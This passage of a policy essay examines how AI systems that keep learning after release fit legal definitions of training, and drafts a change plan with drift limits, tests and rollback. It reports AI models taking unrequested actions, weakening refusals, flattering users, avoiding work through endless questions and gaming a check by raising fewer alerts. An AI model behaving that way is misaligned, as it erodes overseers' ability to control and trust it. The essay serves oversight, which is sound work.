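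**Other weight updates.** There is good evidence that self-training can weaken refusals, but weaker evidence that it increases agency. SEAgent's unsafe completions rose partly because it became more skilled, since it also got much better at ordinary computer tasks. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because a separate measure of unsafe intentions also rose for most kinds of risk. But the agent was following instructions in many of these cases, and the researchers did not measure whether it had become more persistent or sought wider access. The distillation methods that learn from users' messages could plausibly increase agency, but this is still a prediction.

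The case that learning after release can make a system more agentic is strongest for external stores. Zhao and colleagues found a greater tendency to act in all seven models and traced it to the content of the lessons. The simulated service desk learned to issue refunds that nobody had requested. These results show that, in experiments, a store can increase at least one part of agency, unrequested action. They do not show how often this happens in products, and they do not cover task length, persistence or requests for access. Experience can also make a system more careful, as the Moltbook result and the cautious research agent show.

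## Deciding which kinds of learning count as training

The usual definitions of training exclude external stores, so a developer could truthfully write "no further training since release" even if its system has been saving its own lessons in an external library. Whether a regulator should accept that statement depends on how the declaration defines training.

Four tests could determine which kinds of learning count as training. They are whether a process optimised the model's parameters (the weights test), how much computing power the learning used (the computation test), whether the change outlasts the session (the duration test), and whether the system now acts differently by some agreed measure (the behaviour test). Existing laws and proposals rely mainly on weights and computation, which are easier to define than behaviour but only loosely connected with agency.

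### Whether the weights were optimised

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains a clear version of the weights test. It defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", whether through gradients or other kinds of search and learning, and explicitly includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes "methods that do not change the parameters of a trained model, such as prompting".

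Cursor's live loop is clearly a training run under this definition. So is self-distillation from users' messages, even though it has no reward. Training an adapter also counts, because the treaty's definition of a parameter includes anything that specifies how information passes through the network. The case of the model that edited some of its own weights is less certain, but trying edits and keeping those that help looks like a form of search. Saving memories, lessons or skills doesn't count, because they reach the model as text in its context window, as a prompt does.

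California's bill SB 1047 drew a similar line, defining fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a trained model, according to a California Assembly analysis. The governor vetoed the bill, as the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts, so it is only an example of how a law could word the definition.

The weights test has a yes-or-no answer, which an inspector can in principle check by comparing two files. It also matches how most developers use the word "training".

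Its weak point is that it classifies a change by where it is stored, regardless of what the change does. A stored lesson can have the same effect on a particular request as a weight update, so two systems could behave identically even though only one of them would have "trained". Scher and colleagues evidently saw part of this problem, since their technical body would watch for new prompting methods that make an old model perform much better, and could revise the treaty's limits in response. That would help to contain capability in general, but it would not record what a particular system had taught itself.

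The test can also include too much. Test-time training is a training run under the treaty's definition, even if the system deletes the adapter after answering. Conversely, a developer who rounds all the weights to save memory changes nearly every number in the file without optimising anything. A simple file comparison would flag the change, and the inspector would need to ask how it came about.

### How much computing power the learning used

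The case for counting computation is mostly practical. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) point out that computation combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number, which providers can estimate fairly easily. The guidelines accept estimates within a margin of 30%. A threshold also means that regulators don't have to review small experiments.

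#### Before and after deployment in EU law

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so systemic risk, once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10²⁵ operations. According to Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, this total covers pre-training, fine-tuning, the production of synthetic data and any other work meant to make the model more capable "prior to deployment". Read literally, this leaves out any computation used for learning after release.

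Under the broader approach in the guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts at the large pre-training run and includes any later development by the provider or on its behalf, "whether before or after the model has been placed on the market". The duty to keep technical documentation up to date therefore continues after release. A provider whose first estimate falls below 10²⁵ should also keep monitoring computation over the entire lifecycle, in case the total later reaches the threshold. That instruction would have little purpose if computation after release could never count. Yet the guidelines also quote recital 111 and do not resolve the conflict. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

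The guidelines treat all the stages of a model's development as the same model. By that reasoning, deployment happened when the first version went on sale, so it is difficult to argue that a live loop trains each checkpoint before that checkpoint's own deployment.

#### The one-third criterion

Different rules apply when a company modifies somebody else's model. The company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as a sign of such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model.

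A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification and the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the company must also assess and reduce that risk. In its published answers to common questions, the European Commission says it expects modifiers to become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". According to the guidelines, few modifications may currently be large enough to meet the criterion, which is primarily forward-looking.

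#### California's cumulative threshold

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, deals more directly with later training. Its threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶ operations. According to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also describes the total as cumulative. Neither account discusses continuous learning, but neither mentions a cut-off at deployment, so training that continues after deployment would seem to count.

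An older Californian law on training data requires developers to post documentation before each "substantial modification" of a generative AI system becomes available to the public, according to the summary of existing law in SB 53 that CalMatters reproduces. The requirement depends on the size of the change, not on the computation used. A developer that updates a system every five hours could therefore have to post new documentation several times a day or not at all, depending on whether a single small update can count as substantial. The same difficulty will arise under New York's RAISE Act, which also refers to substantially modified models.

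#### Why computation is a poor guide to agency

A stored note to keep retrying could make an agent more persistent with almost no computation. Even as a measure of capability, computation becomes less informative when a system keeps learning. The legal scholar Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that a proxy fixed at training time becomes less reliable once a system can gain abilities through use.

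The guidelines also do not address lessons that a model learns and writes down for itself. Their general rule is that providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, except computation that helps only "through lessons learnt by humans", such as failed experiments that teach engineers a better method. A provider could argue that the model's own notes fall outside this rule because they improve the system without changing the model, and this is probably the more natural reading.

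### A five-hour loop in numbers

The figures in this example are assumptions. They resemble a loop like Cursor's, but Cursor has not published its own. Suppose a model has 32 billion active parameters, meaning the weights that take part in computing each token, and trains on 2 billion tokens in each cycle. The Commission's guidelines give an approximation for large language models:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

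where C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The Commission states it for dense models, which use all their weights for every token; for other models the active parameters are the natural substitute. About two of the six operations run the model forwards, and the other four work out how to adjust the weights. One cycle therefore takes

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.8×10²⁰ operations.

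The draft treaty would require monitoring above 10²² operations and ban post-training runs above 10²³. If each cycle were counted separately, none would come near either limit, even if the loop ran for ten years, but if the cycles were added together, they would pass the monitoring threshold in 5.6 days and the ban threshold in about 54 days.

#### Whether the treaty adds runs together

The treaty's wording supports applying its limits either to each training run separately or to a running total. Article IV sets limits for "any training run", and no article provides for adding separate runs together. But the commentary describes the thresholds in terms of "the total operations used to train an AI", which suggests a running total. The definition of a training run could also lead to a running total, since the whole loop is arguably one endless computational process.

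Another article restricts training methods designed specifically to evade the thresholds. This would probably not apply to Cursor, which keeps its cycles short so that the data come from the current model. A running total is still the better rule, because without one a developer could split any large run into small pieces.

However, it would be hard to apply to a live loop because the treaty requires a report before a run starts. At that point, the developer has no planned end date from which to calculate a total, and users have not yet produced the data.

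The treaty's hardware rules might still catch the loop. They require any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100 chips to be in a monitored facility. At the chip speeds the treaty assumes, completing one cycle's training in five hours would take about 22 H100s. Inspectors would then know about the hardware, but they would still have to determine whether it was training the model or only serving users.

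#### Whether serving users counts

The calculation so far covers only the weight updates, but producing the answers the model later learns from also takes computing power. In reinforcement learning before release, generating those answers is clearly part of training. When a model keeps learning after release, the same work also serves paying customers, who would have received their answers even if no training had followed. The treaty has no rule for dividing this computing power between training and serving customers.

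The Commission's guidelines offer a partial analogy. If a provider generates 100 synthetic examples that are not public and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computation for all 100 towards the cumulative total. Suppose the service in the example handles 20 billion tokens per cycle and trains on 2 billion of them. Running the model forwards takes about two operations per parameter per token, which gives these totals:

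| What counts | Operations per cycle | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates only | 3.8×10²⁰ | 5.6 days | 54 days |
| Updates, and producing the tokens used in them | 5.1×10²⁰ | 4.2 days | 41 days |
| Updates, and producing all 20 billion tokens | 1.7×10²¹ | 1.5 days | 13 days |

Counting every token seems excessive. The Commission counts discarded examples because the provider needed them to find the good ones, whereas a live service generates most of its answers for other reasons. Counting only the tokens the system trains on is easier to justify, and it makes training in a live service comparable with the same training in a simulator. A declaration should at least state which method it uses, since the choice can change the total by a factor of four.

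#### The same loop under EU and Californian rules

If only weight updates count, the loop adds about 6.7×10²³ operations a year, which is less than 1% of California's threshold but nearly 7% of the EU's. A model that took 9.5×10²⁴ operations to train before release would cross the EU threshold after about nine months under the lifecycle reading, but never under the literal reading of recital 111.

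If another company ran the loop on a base model that took 3×10²⁴ operations, the figure that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-V3, it would reach the one-third criterion in about 18 months. If the company could not find out how many operations the base model took, it would reach the criterion in 18 days for a model without systemic risk and in almost five years for one with it. The updates are the same in every case, and none of these results depends on whether the model has become more agentic.

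### Whether the change outlasts the session

The duration test treats a memory file, a saved skill, a rewritten harness and new weights alike, and excludes only in-context learning. An assessor can often apply the test without inspecting the system's internals, by teaching an assistant something, starting a new session and making a related request. The request has to be related because many systems retrieve a lesson only when it seems relevant.

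None of the laws and proposals above uses this test. The EU's idea of a lifecycle comes closest, but it covers only development by the provider or on its behalf. When a chatbot takes notes about its users, it is unclear whether the provider is developing the model.

The developer decides what counts as a session. A chat may last ten minutes, while a coding agent might work for three weeks in one session, writing summaries for itself as its context window fills. Wilf-Townsend mentions that Claude writes such summaries in long sessions. Such an agent could change considerably before its session ended. A declaration form could prevent this by treating every 24 hours of continuous work as a new session, although any such limit is somewhat arbitrary.

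The test also doesn't show how important a change is. A saved note such as "Prefers morning flights" and a script that files a report every week both outlast the session.

### Whether measured behaviour changed

Of the four tests, only the behaviour test can measure agency directly. Under this test, learning counts as training if the system's behaviour drifts from the baseline by more than a set limit, for example an increase of five percentage points in how often the system continues after a refusal. A developer can't avoid the limit by moving the learning from weights to notes, because the test measures behaviour regardless of where the system stores what it has learned.

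The EU's rule for modified models is based on a similar idea. The European Commission is concerned with significant changes in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and uses the one-third criterion as a convenient substitute. Its guidelines refer to general EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes meant to alter its performance, purpose or type. The Commission's list does not include agency, though a large enough increase in agency might affect systemic risk.

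The drawback is that a reliable comparison needs hundreds or thousands of test runs, and a developer who has to decide whether tonight's update counts as training cannot wait for them.

If the behaviour test defined training, two companies could use the same method on similar data, and only the one whose system happened to change would count as having trained it. This is reasonable in a rule about when a declaration expires, but awkward in a rule about what a developer has to write down beforehand.

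### Five kinds of learning under the four tests

The table applies the tests to five kinds of system. The computation column uses the treaty's monitoring threshold of 10²² operations and counts only weight updates. The last column gives the likely result, which an assessor would still have to measure.

| Kind of learning | Weights optimised? | Reaches 10²² operations? | Outlasts the session? | Behaviour changed? |
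|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live reinforcement-learning loop | Yes | No for each cycle; yes within six days if added up | Yes | Likely over many cycles, in a direction that depends on the rewards |
| Separate weights for each user | Yes | No | Yes, for that user | Varies between users, and an average may hide large changes |
| User memory | No | No | Yes | Usually little, but "don't ask before booking" could change a lot |
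| Self-written skill library | No | No | Yes | Likely: longer tasks and perhaps unrequested work |
| Document retrieval | No, unless use also trains the search model | No | Only if the system adds documents | Little with a fixed library; more if it stores its own plans and reports |

The weights and computation tests give the most different results for personal weights. If a model has 8 billion parameters and a user produces 200,000 tokens of training data a month, the Commission's formula gives about 10¹⁶ operations per user. Training for 100,000 such users would take about 10²¹ operations in total, a tenth of the monitoring line. A rule based on computation would therefore miss all 100,000 versions, including any that had learned to ignore a refusal.

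The most serious error is to overlook skills that a system writes for itself. Tests based on weights or computation would not count these as training, but the system may now work for hours on jobs it could not finish at release. If a declaration ignored such changes, a regulator might continue to treat an agent as a tool and supervise it less than it needs.

The duration test has the opposite problem with user memory, where it covers too much. If every saved fact required a report, a regulator would receive millions of notes about allergies and flight times, which would waste time and expose personal information. Wilf-Townsend also warns that continuously monitoring individual users' systems could raise privacy concerns.

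The weights test can be too strict with a live loop, since many single updates make no measurable difference. A company that had to write a full declaration every five hours would probably stop the loop or submit forms that nobody read. It might also move the learning into an external store, where the test would not require a declaration. This is a strong reason not to use the weights test alone, because it would push companies towards the kind of learning that experiments have most clearly linked to unrequested action.

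The costs are unequal. For a claim that a system is a tool, overlooking a new habit of acting alone is worse than recording a harmless preference. The most workable solution is to give each test a different job:

- The duration test decides what the declaration has to cover. Anything that outlasts the session needs an entry, though for ordinary user memory a short description of what the system may save would be enough.
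- The weights test decides what the declaration calls training. Those entries need the data, methods, rewards and computing power.
- The computation test supplies a running total for the weight updates. A small total does not excuse the developer from reporting them.
- The behaviour test decides when the original claim no longer holds, whatever caused the change.

This arrangement keeps the ordinary meaning of "training" but prevents developers from using that meaning to avoid disclosure. Developers would describe each update rule rather than every update, much as EU law already makes some allowance for changes that a provider determines in advance.

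### Who the trainer is when users cause the change

Wilf-Townsend uses the example of an insurance tool to illustrate the problem. A developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company then retrains the model for insurance work and sells a product built on it. An insurance agent uses the product and, over time, unintentionally changes the model until it discriminates illegally against clients.

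Each of them is arguably responsible. The agent's use caused the change, but the agent did not intend it and probably had no way to test for it. The developer understands the model best, but the model it delivered did not discriminate. The software company chose to adapt a general model to a field with particular risks, but it too may have supplied a product that worked properly at first.

Wilf-Townsend argues more broadly that learning after release separates expertise from control. The large AI companies now have both, which makes them an obvious target for regulation. If users can permanently change a model, some control passes to people who know much less about it. This also complicates proposals to regulate companies' practices instead of individual models, because important changes may happen after the company has finished its own development work.

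He considers the answer easier when a user deliberately modifies a model to do something illegal. That user should bear some responsibility, but the threat of a lawsuit may not deter people who are hard to identify or cannot pay damages. He expects pressure for continuous monitoring, closer attention to individual copies, or rules on how developers allow their models to change. He acknowledges that all this is speculative and sets aside agents that develop autonomy as a separate problem. The argument still seems to apply to them, since users who keep telling an assistant to stop asking questions may make it more persistent without realising it.

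Who must write the entry in a declaration is a narrower question than who is liable. The most suitable party is whoever chooses the update rule and can switch it off, because they know how the system turns experience into changes, even if they can't predict each thing it learns. Users supply the data, but so did the writers of web pages used in pre-training, and nobody regards them as the model's trainers. By this standard, Cursor trained Composer, even though the rewards came from programmers' reactions.

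The European Commission similarly suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or another company has modified a model, for example when a customer fine-tunes it through the provider's interface. For a store of lessons, the equivalent would be control over the harness that writes and retrieves them.

The answer is less clear when several parties share control. If an open-source agent learns on a user's own computer, the programmers who wrote its update rule may not know who is running it. The person or company that switches on the learning would then have to take responsibility, even if they can't assess the result. Wilf-Townsend likewise expects much to depend on whether AI companies continue to host each user's version or the learning moves to computers users control.

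When a commercial service such as CLaaS trains adapters for other companies' agents, there can be no party with a duty to document that training. Under the EU guidelines, the original developer's lifecycle covers only development that it does itself or that others do on its behalf. The service would become a provider only if it reached the one-third criterion. For a model trained on 36 trillion tokens, the service would have to train on roughly another 12 trillion, even if training an adapter used as much compute per token as training the whole model. A customer who produced 200,000 tokens a month would need 60 million months to supply that many.

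Neither company would then have to document what the adapter had learned. A declaration for such a service would need to name one party responsible for the original weights, another for the adapters and perhaps a third for the memory store.

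## Writing a declaration that covers later updates

The developer of a learning system can freeze the system and declare each new version, declare the update rule in advance with limits on its effects, or report changes at fixed intervals. The choice determines how much the developer pays for oversight and how far the system can change before an outside body learns of it.

### Freezing, limiting or reporting

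A frozen system is the easiest to judge, because the assessor examines the same system that people use. For a claim about agency, the developer would have to freeze the external store and the harness as well as the weights, which means switching off memory or clearing it after every session.

This approach has caused problems for makers of medical software. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) describes how manufacturers in Europe and the United States needed new approval to update a model that reads medical scans. In July 2023, only seven of 35 European approval bodies offered an audit within a year. Manufacturers therefore rarely updated their models, even though such models get worse as hospitals buy new scanners and their mix of patients changes. Only 2% of the AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration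 (FDA) reported an update with new data.

Declaring the update rule with limits puts most of the work at the start. The developer has to describe the rule, build the tests and persuade a reviewer that the limits are tight enough. After that, updates within the limits need no further permission. The main weakness is that an update can change the system in ways the tests do not measure.

Reporting at intervals takes the least work and is the most permissive form. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to submit confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from models they run internally. Kwon and Casper (2026) warn in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that quarterly reports may amount to "periodic snapshots of moving targets". In their hypothetical example, a developer assesses a system in January and fine-tunes it daily throughout February. By March,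 the system may be substantially different without having triggered any duty to disclose.

| Form | Main cost to the developer | What can reach users undeclared |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze and declare each version | A full declaration every time, and slower improvement | Nothing that the freeze covers; memory and new tools if it covers only the weights |
| Declare the update rule with limits | Tests, records and the loss of some useful updates | Changes within the limits, and changes that no test measures |
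| Declare at intervals | One report per period | Everything since the last report |

Freezing is probably the best choice for a product with two new versions a year. It does not work for a loop that produces a checkpoint every five hours, but a change plan is useful there. Laws on AI and on medical devices already allow similar plans.

### Changes fixed in advance under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people's credit. Before selling such a system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a "substantial modification" if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if the provider did not foresee it in the assessment and it affects compliance. The system then needs a new assessment.

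Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn does not count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined the change at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, apply these articles to different kinds of change. Periodic retraining or controlled online learning can fall under the exception if the provider has defined the permitted updates and the expected shifts in performance. If a system goes from supporting a decision to making it automatically, its intended purpose changes and it requires a new assessment. On this reading, a provider could retrain a recruitment tool every month on recruiters' choices, but could not use the exception to let the tool start rejecting applicants by itself.

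The case is harder if the tool drifts into sending rejections without anyone deciding that it should. The provider determines the intended purpose, so the documented purpose would not change. A regulator would then have to argue that the drift was unforeseen and affected compliance, for example with the rules on human oversight.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left both provisions unchanged. It changed the definition of a safety component in Article 3, added two definitions of company sizes, and replaced a different paragraph of Article 43. It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

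The exception is therefore largely untested, and the Act does not say how broadly a provider may describe its future changes. A provider might try to cover "any update that improves user satisfaction", wording that would have covered the flattering version of GPT-4o. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance on systems whose behaviour changes while they run.

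### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA traditionally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Changes generally require another submission. In 2019 the agency proposed an alternative for AI, the predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer submits with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without another submission.

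The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. Software that looks for blood clots in lung scans can serve as an illustration:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes, such as retraining the software to read images from two new models of scanner.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will manage the data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update.
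- The impact assessment weighs benefits against risks. Retraining might find more clots on the new scanners but miss more on the old ones, so the manufacturer has to explain how it would prevent that.

The FDA's current guidance dates from August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that this version also explains when a change still needs a new submission and includes a flowchart for deciding. The FDA's recommendations do not bind manufacturers. According to González and colleagues, a plan can cover new input devices, retraining, changes to the model's architecture and small extensions such as an additional group of patients. It cannot cover a new intended use or a change that introduces new risks.

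Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of those plans, 72% reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of modifications, a protocol, a scheme for notifying users and an impact assessment.

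The published count does not show whether any of the 43 plans covers a device that learns continuously, and no public source appears to identify one. The FDA's plans are therefore a good precedent for retraining that the manufacturer schedules and checks, but not yet for continuous learning.

### An automatic gate for a lender's software

A medical manufacturer can have people examine each planned update, but a system that proposes hundreds of changes to itself needs an automatic gate to admit or reject each one. Akhtyamov (2026) designs such a gate in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, for AI agents that help a lender process credit applications. The model's weights stay fixed and only the harness may change, because a reviewer can read a change to an instruction but not a change to billions of numbers.

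The experiment simulates the step in which the lender screens a customer's owners. Software flags an owner who has a worrying record, such as bad press or political office, and holds at least 25% of the customer through a first company. The rule then changes. For example, the threshold rises to 40%, or the rule starts to use the owner's effective stake along a chain of companies. Someone who owns half of a company that owns 40% of the customer has an effective stake of 20%. After the change, the old harness raises too many alerts.

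One loop makes small edits, such as a different threshold. If it fails repeatedly, a second loop replaces the whole check with another from a fixed library. Every proposal has to meet two conditions. First, it must reduce the kind of error that prompted it. The gate computes

ĝ = (b − c) / n

where b is the number of test cases that the change corrects, c the number that it newly gets wrong, and n the number of cases in which this kind of error is possible. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for ĝ has to be above zero. Second, of all the cases that the current version gets right, the new one may get at most 0.5% wrong.

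In one run, the first proposal was to stop flagging owners formally designated by an authority. Among 4,561 cases, it removed 287 false alerts and added 4. This reduction of 6.2 percentage points met the first condition. But the proposal also got 864 of 6,696 previously correct cases wrong, or 12.9%, because it cleared owners whom the lender should have flagged. The gate rejected it and later admitted a check based on the effective stake, which reduced false alerts by 26.3 points and got only 0.31% of the previously correct cases wrong.

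Over 90 runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposals, and none of those admitted increased errors on data the gate had not seen. Akhtyamov also ran the loops with a weaker check, which admitted any change that reduced the errors visible in recent work. With that check, the loops made 550 changes, 309 of them harmful, and in 49 of the 90 runs the software ended up missing more than 10% of the owners it should have flagged. Analysts in the simulation reviewed every alert but only 5% of the cleared cases, so the loops could reduce visible errors by raising fewer alerts. A live loop that learns from users' complaints has the same weakness when the people it harms never complain.

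The gate also blocked the correct replacement in five of ten runs after the largest structural change to the rule, because random errors in the simulation pushed the replacement over the 0.5% limit. Doubling the limit solved the problem without admitting a harmful change. The gate also needed test answers that reflected the new rule. With the old answers, it rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the correct one 470 times, so a person still has to specify which answers are correct.

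These results support the idea of a gate but not yet its use with language models. Simple programs stood in for the agent and the part that proposed changes, the data were artificial, and the library already contained the correct check. The absence of harmful changes is also weak evidence, as Akhtyamov acknowledges, because the gate's test cases and the unseen ones came from the same stream. No regulator has reviewed the design. Revised American guidance for banks' models, issued in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI, so lenders have no official template to compare it with.

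### Why small losses have to count from the baseline

Akhtyamov's second condition compares each proposal with the version in use. That did little harm in the experiment, where the gate admitted at most four changes per run, but in a fast loop the same kind of comparison could let a system change almost without limit.

Suppose an assistant asks for approval in 95% of the cases where it should. The developer's rule allows each update to lower this rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, which sounds strict. With a cycle of five hours, there are 432 updates in 90 days. If a is the approval rate and the subscript counts updates, the rule

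aₖ₊₁ ≥ aₖ − 0.1

permits

a₄₃₂ = 95 − 432 × 0.1 = 51.8.

The assistant could lose 43 points and ask for approval only about half the time, even if every update followed the rule. A limit measured from the baseline, such as aₖ ≥ a₀ − 2, would stop the same decline after 20 updates, or about four days.

This is the worst case. If each update raised or lowered the rate by 0.1 point at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and after 432 updates the rate would typically be about 2 points from where it started (0.1 × √432). The larger loss happens only if the updates consistently lower the rate. A reward can cause this, for instance if users are slightly happier whenever the assistant doesn't interrupt them.

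Tests that compare consecutive versions would not reveal the decline either, because a drop of 0.1 point is too small to detect with a practical number of runs.

Kwon and Casper find the same weakness in current laws. They argue that a company's internal systems can change through adjustments that "individually appear minor but collectively shift capabilities significantly". They base this on how the systems and laws work, not on measurements. The EU's code of practice requires a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but leaves the provider to judge what is material. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, developers likewise write their own criteria for when a modified model requires new disclosures. A company could honestly judge each of 432 updates to be immaterial and report none of them.

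### A model change plan

This plan is for a fictional office assistant that reads email, drafts replies and books meetings when asked. A shared adapter learns from all users every five hours, and the assistant keeps a memory store for each user. At release, the assistant continued after a refusal in 10% of test runs and took one unrequested action per 100 ordinary jobs. The numbers in the clauses are proposals that a regulator and a developer could adjust.

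#### Clause 1: what may change

> The provider may change the adapter's weights using the declared update rule. The assistant may save facts and preferences in a user's memory store. It may not save code or entries about when to ask for approval. The main weights, harness, tools, permissions and update rule stay fixed.

Anything the clause does not list as changeable is fixed, so the provider cannot exploit a kind of change that nobody thought to forbid. The ban on saved code rules out skills the assistant writes for itself, which can let it complete longer jobs.

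A filter may still miss an entry such as "the user is busy, no need to check". It is safer to enforce approval outside the model, with a booking tool that does not work until the user confirms.

Akhtyamov does the opposite, keeping the weights fixed and letting the harness change. That makes changes easier to read, but a harness also controls how often the model runs and when it stops. A plan that used this design for a claim about agency would have to keep those parts of the harness fixed.

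#### Clause 2: permitted data and rewards

> Updates use only conversations from the previous 24 hours with users who have agreed to this use. A draft or booking earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it. An invalid tool call also earns −1. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings make up at most 10% of the total reward. No reward favours finishing without approval or penalises asking a question, refusing or stopping.

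The cap on ratings responds to the GPT-4o case, in which the harm came from the weight given to ratings. The last sentence protects the behaviour that the tool claim depends on. But if the assistant learned to avoid work by asking endless questions, as Composer did, the provider could not simply penalise the questions. It would have to pause the loop and ask for an amendment, so the outside body needs a quick procedure for small corrections.

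Self-distillation from users' messages uses no reward, so for such a system this clause would state which messages the model may learn from. It would exclude those in which users tell the model to stop asking.

#### Clause 3: banned task types

> Updates exclude any task that ran for more than 30 minutes without a message from the user, any task the assistant started by itself, and any task in which it made a payment, deleted files, sought wider access or continued after a refusal.

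Without this clause, the live loop could gradually become agentic reinforcement learning on long tasks while the original declaration still described training on short ones. Records in which the assistant correctly stopped stay in the data, because lessons from refusals helped preserve safety in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

The ban cannot guarantee that persistence stays the same, because a habit learned on ten-minute tasks may carry over to longer ones, so the plan also needs tests.

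#### Clause 4: tests for each update

> Before each update, the provider runs 60 persistence tests. Every week it runs 2,000 persistence tests, 2,000 tests of requests for wider access, and 5,000 ordinary jobs. Every month it measures task length and tests the assistant with 300 randomly chosen memory stores. An outside assessor writes a third of the tasks and keeps them secret.

The short test would catch a sudden jump in persistence from 10% to 30% about four times in five, but it would miss a slow rise, which the weekly tests are meant to catch. If a run takes ten minutes, the weekly tests need 1,500 hours of running time a week, or about nine copies of the assistant working around the clock. A large company could afford that, but it would be a burden for a small one, which could update less often instead.

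The secret tasks make it harder for the loop to produce a system that behaves well only in familiar tests. They should come from a different source from the training conversations, to avoid the weakness in Akhtyamov's check. The memory stores contain private information, so the provider would have to remove personal details or test only the stores of users who agree. If none of the 300 stores shows a serious change, then probably at most about 1% of all stores have one.

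#### Clause 5: limit on drift

> Compared with the version at release, the assistant may continue after a refusal in at most five more runs per 100, and may request wider access in at most five more runs per 100. It may take at most one more unrequested action per 100 jobs. The task length at which it succeeds half the time may at most double. For the three rates, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the increase must stay within the limit.

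The last sentence requires the provider to show that the drift is small. Suppose measured persistence rises 2 points, from 10% to 12%. With 700 runs per version, the upper end of the interval is about 5.3 points, so the assistant fails. With 2,000 runs, it is about 3.9 points, and the assistant passes. If the limit applied only to the measured rise, a provider could benefit from running small, imprecise tests.

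The limit on task length is looser because longer tasks may reflect only greater skill. If a system reaches that limit, an assessor should look more closely at the other measures.

#### Clause 6: rollback

> The provider keeps the release version permanently and every later version for 90 days, and can restore any of them within an hour. If a weekly test result exceeds a limit, the provider restores the last version that passed and pauses learning until it has found the cause.

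Storage is not a serious obstacle. Even if a loop updated all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model, 432 complete copies at two bytes per weight would take up about 28 terabytes, and adapters are far smaller.

Restoring the adapter does not change the memory stores, so the provider also has to be able to return a store to its state on an earlier date.

#### Clause 7: log and notice to users

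> Before an update goes live, the provider records fingerprints of the old and new versions, the data and rewards used, the test results, the decision and the total computing power used so far. It also records rejected updates. It notifies users when any measure has moved half as far as its limit allows.

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If each record also contains the fingerprint of the record before it, nobody can delete or reorder entries without breaking the chain. Akhtyamov used this method for 43,814 records, and all the chains were intact. The FDA sees a similar need for order. Its final guidance of December 2024 added a section on version control, according to the professional society RAPS (2024).

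The notice to users deals with what Hatherley calls update opacity, which is when even an expert cannot say why a model's current version answers the same input differently from the previous one. People learn from experience when to trust a system, and an unannounced update can make that experience misleading. For example, a manager who has learned that the assistant always asks before accepting an invitation will stop checking the calendar, and may not notice if an update changes that behavior.

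Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for when a change matters enough to tell a particular group of users, even if the system still complies with the law. They reject both silence and a notice for every update, since nobody would read 144 notices a month. In their example, a system stays at the highest level of trustworthiness as long as its accuracy is above 90%. Its accuracy could fall from 97% to 91% without changing that level, but a doctor relying on the system would want to know. Half the drift limit is a simple version of such a threshold.

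#### Clause 8: triggers for a new declaration

> The provider needs a new declaration before it changes anything that clause 1 fixes, gives the assistant a new purpose, or keeps in use a version that exceeds a limit. It also needs one after two rollbacks in 90 days, after any gap in the log, and in any case after 12 months.

These triggers leave the provider little room to decide that a change is immaterial. Two rollbacks in a quarter suggest that the update rule itself tends to increase the system's agency, so repairing one version at a time would not be enough.

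Each new declaration sets a new baseline, so small steps could again add up, only more slowly. A system whose persistence rose by two points a year could stay within clause 5 every time and still be ten points above its first release after five years. A new declaration should therefore also report the difference from the first release, and the outside body should judge the tool claim on that difference.

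### Whether anyone can foresee a general-purpose system's changes

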